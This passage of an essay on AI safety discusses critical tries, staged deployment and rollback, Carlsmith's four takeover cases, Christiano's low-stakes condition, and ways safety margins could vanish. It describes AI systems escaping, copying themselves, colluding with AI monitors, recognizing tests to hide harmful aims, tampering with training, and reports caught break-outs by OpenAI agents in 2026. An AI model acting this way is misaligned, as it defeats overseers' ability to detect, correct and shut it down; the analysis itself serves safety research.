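Small satellites give a rough idea of how much familiar parts help. A former aerospace engineer commented under the post that about half of the miniature satellites called CubeSats launched up to 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. The share later fell to about 20%, partly because a few serious companies launched many identical ones, and partly because newcomers could buy parts that had already flown, which made a team's first satellite less of a first attempt. AI developers also reuse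 methods from one model to the next, but they understand much less about why those methods work.

Suppose the critical system differs from the last one tested in ten ways, and each difference has an independent chance of defeating the safeguards. If each chance is 2%, the safeguards have about an 18% chance of failing, and if each is 10%, about 65%. People can therefore agree on the structure of the argument and still reach very different conclusions, depending on how many lessons from testing they expect to transfer.

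The result also depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent disaster, and each fails independently a third of the time, all three will fail together in only about 4% of cases. But if the same company built all three on the same model, a single flaw might defeat them all, and the risk would rise toward a third.

Kokotajlo estimates the chance of success at roughly two in three if there is only one critical try and people show ordinary optimism. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%. He expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may build the next. After accounting for secrecy, poor understanding of how models work and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% to 90% if companies carry on as planned. His overall estimate of disaster is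 lower, since governments might agree on rules first. These are one forecaster's judgments, and nobody has data that could confirm them.

Marks expects work on weaker systems to improve the odds considerably. The benefit depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use that time and how closely the systems resemble later ones. Staged deployment can improve all three if each stage is long enough and the steps between stages are small.

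Christiano thinks AI systems will become more intelligent in small steps and developers will keep training them along the way, so no method has to survive a sudden large increase in intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that a gradual change can still be too fast, and gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. In 1940 German troops came through the lightly defended Ardennes forest. They arrived one unit after another, but France could not use what it learned from the first unit to rebuild its defenses before the next arrived.

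On this point the current evidence favors Yudkowsky. The time horizons METR measures are growing fairly steadily, but so fast that models at the end of a two-year safety research project would have time horizons about 100 times as long as those at the start.

### Carlsmith's four cases

Carlsmith makes the idea of a critical try more precise by asking when AI systems could take over if they tried. He calls this a decisive strategic advantage. Until AIs have one, people are safe from takeover whatever the systems want, because none of them could succeed. Afterward, safety depends on what they choose to do. He distinguishes four ways in which this could happen, and the prospects for staging and rollback differ between them:

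| Who could take over | Can staging help? | Can rollback help? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | Yes, by keeping any one system from gaining enough power | Only before the system has that power |
| Several systems acting together | Yes, by limiting how they communicate and how far people rely on them | Only if people can do it without those systems |
| Many systems acting separately within a short period | Partly, by not giving them all the same model or access at once | Up to the number that people can handle at once |
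| Many systems acting separately over a long period | Yes, by giving people time to notice each failure | Yes, if people recognize the failures |

In most of Yudkowsky's examples, a single AI system becomes able to overpower everyone else. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid this, and should try, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. Staged release can help by giving defenders early access and keeping a new model's permissions narrow. Rollback can't help once a system has a decisive advantage, because people can no longer switch it off. The danger is that people may not know when a system has reached that point.

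People will probably use AI to guard against AI, since a human team can't keep up with a superhuman hacker. It may then be impossible for any single system to take over, but the AI guards and the systems they watch might do so together. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Carlsmith agrees that this case is hard to avoid, but says that the systems also need a way to coordinate, and that people might deny them one for a while by monitoring their communication. To roll back a deployment, people need a way to shut systems down that doesn't depend on AI agents. If a company's monitor, security software and shutdown tool all run on the same model, they amount to a single safeguard.

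AI systems could also overwhelm people without coordinating, if many of them act within a short period. Carlsmith gives the example of a war or natural disaster that gives many systems a good opportunity to seize power. This is even harder to prevent than coordinated action, because cutting off communication between the systems is not enough. Suppose a country's response teams can contain five escaped systems a week. They could manage one escape a month, but 50 in the same week would take ten weeks to contain, and the last ones could copy themselves or do permanent damage in that time. Staged deployment can make this less likely, because a fault in a new model affects fewer systems at a time if companies don't all install it at once.

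Ordinary correction works best when separate systems fail over a long period. If one system escapes in January and another in July, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. But they have to notice each escape and avoid becoming so dependent on AI in the meantime that they can't do without it, as the benefits office became when it replaced its caseworkers.

A developer's tests mostly cover the first case because they examine one model at a time. A model could pass all of them and still add to the danger in the other three cases.

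### Christiano's low-stakes condition

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a situation with no critical try. Stakes are low if no small group of decisions by the AI matters much. People then care only about how the system behaves on average, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If it starts to behave badly, retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

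Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can cost. The second, *k*, is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The third, *T*, is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

**ρ × k × √T**

If *T* rises from 10,000 decisions to a million, this limit rises only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove results like this for simple kinds of learning. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

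The product ρ*k* is roughly the damage a system can do before retraining corrects it. Suppose an online shop lets an AI approve refunds of up to $50, and the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day. With weekly retraining, the shop can lose at most 7,000 × $50, or $350,000, before the correction, which a large shop can survive. A faster AI that makes 10,000 decisions a day could lose $3.5 million in the same week. If the shop also lets the AI transfer its cash reserves, one decision could ruin the shop, however often it retrains the AI.

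Both numbers tend to rise as systems become more capable. People trust the systems with bigger decisions, which raises ρ, and the systems make more decisions in the same time, which raises *k*. A developer can hold ρ down with spending limits and narrow permissions, and can lower *k* by monitoring and retraining more often. These measures also keep margins in possible harm and in time.

The condition holds fairly well for an AI that recommends films or drafts emails for a person to check, but not for one that can release stolen data, attack a power grid or help someone make a pathogen. It also fails if the AI can tamper with its own training, because retraining is supposed to correct the AI. Christiano states this as a requirement that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people.

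Whether stakes are low also depends on who bears the loss. OpenAI could correct GPT-4o's flattery with a rollback and later training, so no single conversation was critical for the company. But one conversation could do permanent harm to a user who acted on a delusion the chatbot had encouraged.

Even when the condition holds, people can still lose control slowly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of tiny steps. If people don't understand the steps, they can't tell which ones are errors that retraining should fix, and the situation gradually gets worse.

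Christiano proposed the condition to divide the research, so that people could work on recognizing good behavior separately from preventing catastrophes. He did not claim that the world meets it. A later commenter on the post argues that researchers have now more or less solved the low-stakes half. That seems premature, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model fell short in alignment tests.

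### How the margin could disappear without warning

A developer watching its safety margin shrink steadily could plan when to stop. There are several reasons why it might not get the chance.

*A system may behave well only while it is weak or watched.* Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden harmful aim. If tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If such a model can often recognize tests, and they would expose it only 20% of the time, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Reviews of the evidence in 2025 and 2026 found that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, so developers should expect clean results to become weaker evidence over time unless the tests also improve.

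An AI system may act faster than people can respond. OpenAI noticed the July 2026 break-in by its agents only after it was over. The company now aims to respond within about an hour of detecting a problem, but that would still be too slow for a system that needed only minutes.

*There may be copies that nobody can recall.* Developers already can't recall open-weight models once they are released, and a capable enough system might copy itself to machines that its developer doesn't control. Such copies are not always catastrophic. One commenter under *Irretrievability* imagined an AI-driven computer virus that nobody could fully remove but that people could live with. Being unable to recall a model matters most when the model later becomes more dangerous, for example because someone finds a better way to use it.

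*Many systems may fail together.* If thousands of companies run the same model, they share its faults. A rare situation that triggers one of those faults, such as a financial panic, could trigger it at every company on the same day. Small trials will not reveal the fault if none of them includes that situation.

In each case, the usual measurements can look normal until shortly before the margin is gone. A steady increase in ability, without a sudden leap in intelligence, is therefore enough for premise 3 of Yudkowsky's argument if the system's behavior changes only when it has a real chance of success.

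### Would clumsy attempts come first?

The main reply is that weak systems would try to deceive people or seize power before they were good at it, so developers would catch them and learn how to prevent the next attempt. Carlsmith mentions this as one way to learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect such warnings. A system can't easily hide its full ability while it waits for a better moment, because training selects for models that do impressive work over models that hold back. So before anyone has an AI that could defeat humanity with some extraordinary invention, other AIs will do slightly less impressive things. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. Deception might hide other faults, as Yudkowsky says, but researchers who learn to deal with it can then find those too.

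Christiano's first reason is stronger for a model's abilities than for its intentions. Training rewards a model for showing what it can do, but not for showing what it would do with more power, so a model could perform as well as it can and still hide a harmful aim.

*AGI Ruin* also warns that training a model until a detector no longer finds bad intentions may improve the model's intentions, or may only make the bad ones harder to detect. A company that finds ten attempts at deception and retrains the model until it finds none can't tell which has happened without a second detector that played no part in the training. Keeping some tests out of training is therefore one of the more useful precautions a developer can take, though it gives up some information that could have improved the model.

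The evidence so far supports part of the reply. OpenAI caught clumsy break-outs by AI systems in 2026, and what it learned improved its detection more than its containment. But these systems were nowhere near able to overpower humanity, so their failures can't show how a system would behave if it could.

For a warning to help, someone also has to stop in response. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in interpretability because it might expose a dangerous system in time and turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. A commenter on the post replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. Kokotajlo has seen this happen in war games at the AI Futures Project. In several, the AI systems warned that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and asked for more time, but the people playing the chief executives overruled them.

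Real companies have behaved somewhat better than the players did. OpenAI paused training in 2026, but only for days or weeks at a time, and Kokotajlo doubts that any company would stop for a year while its rivals continued. If a caught attempt revealed a fault that took a year to understand, the developer would need its competitors to stop too.
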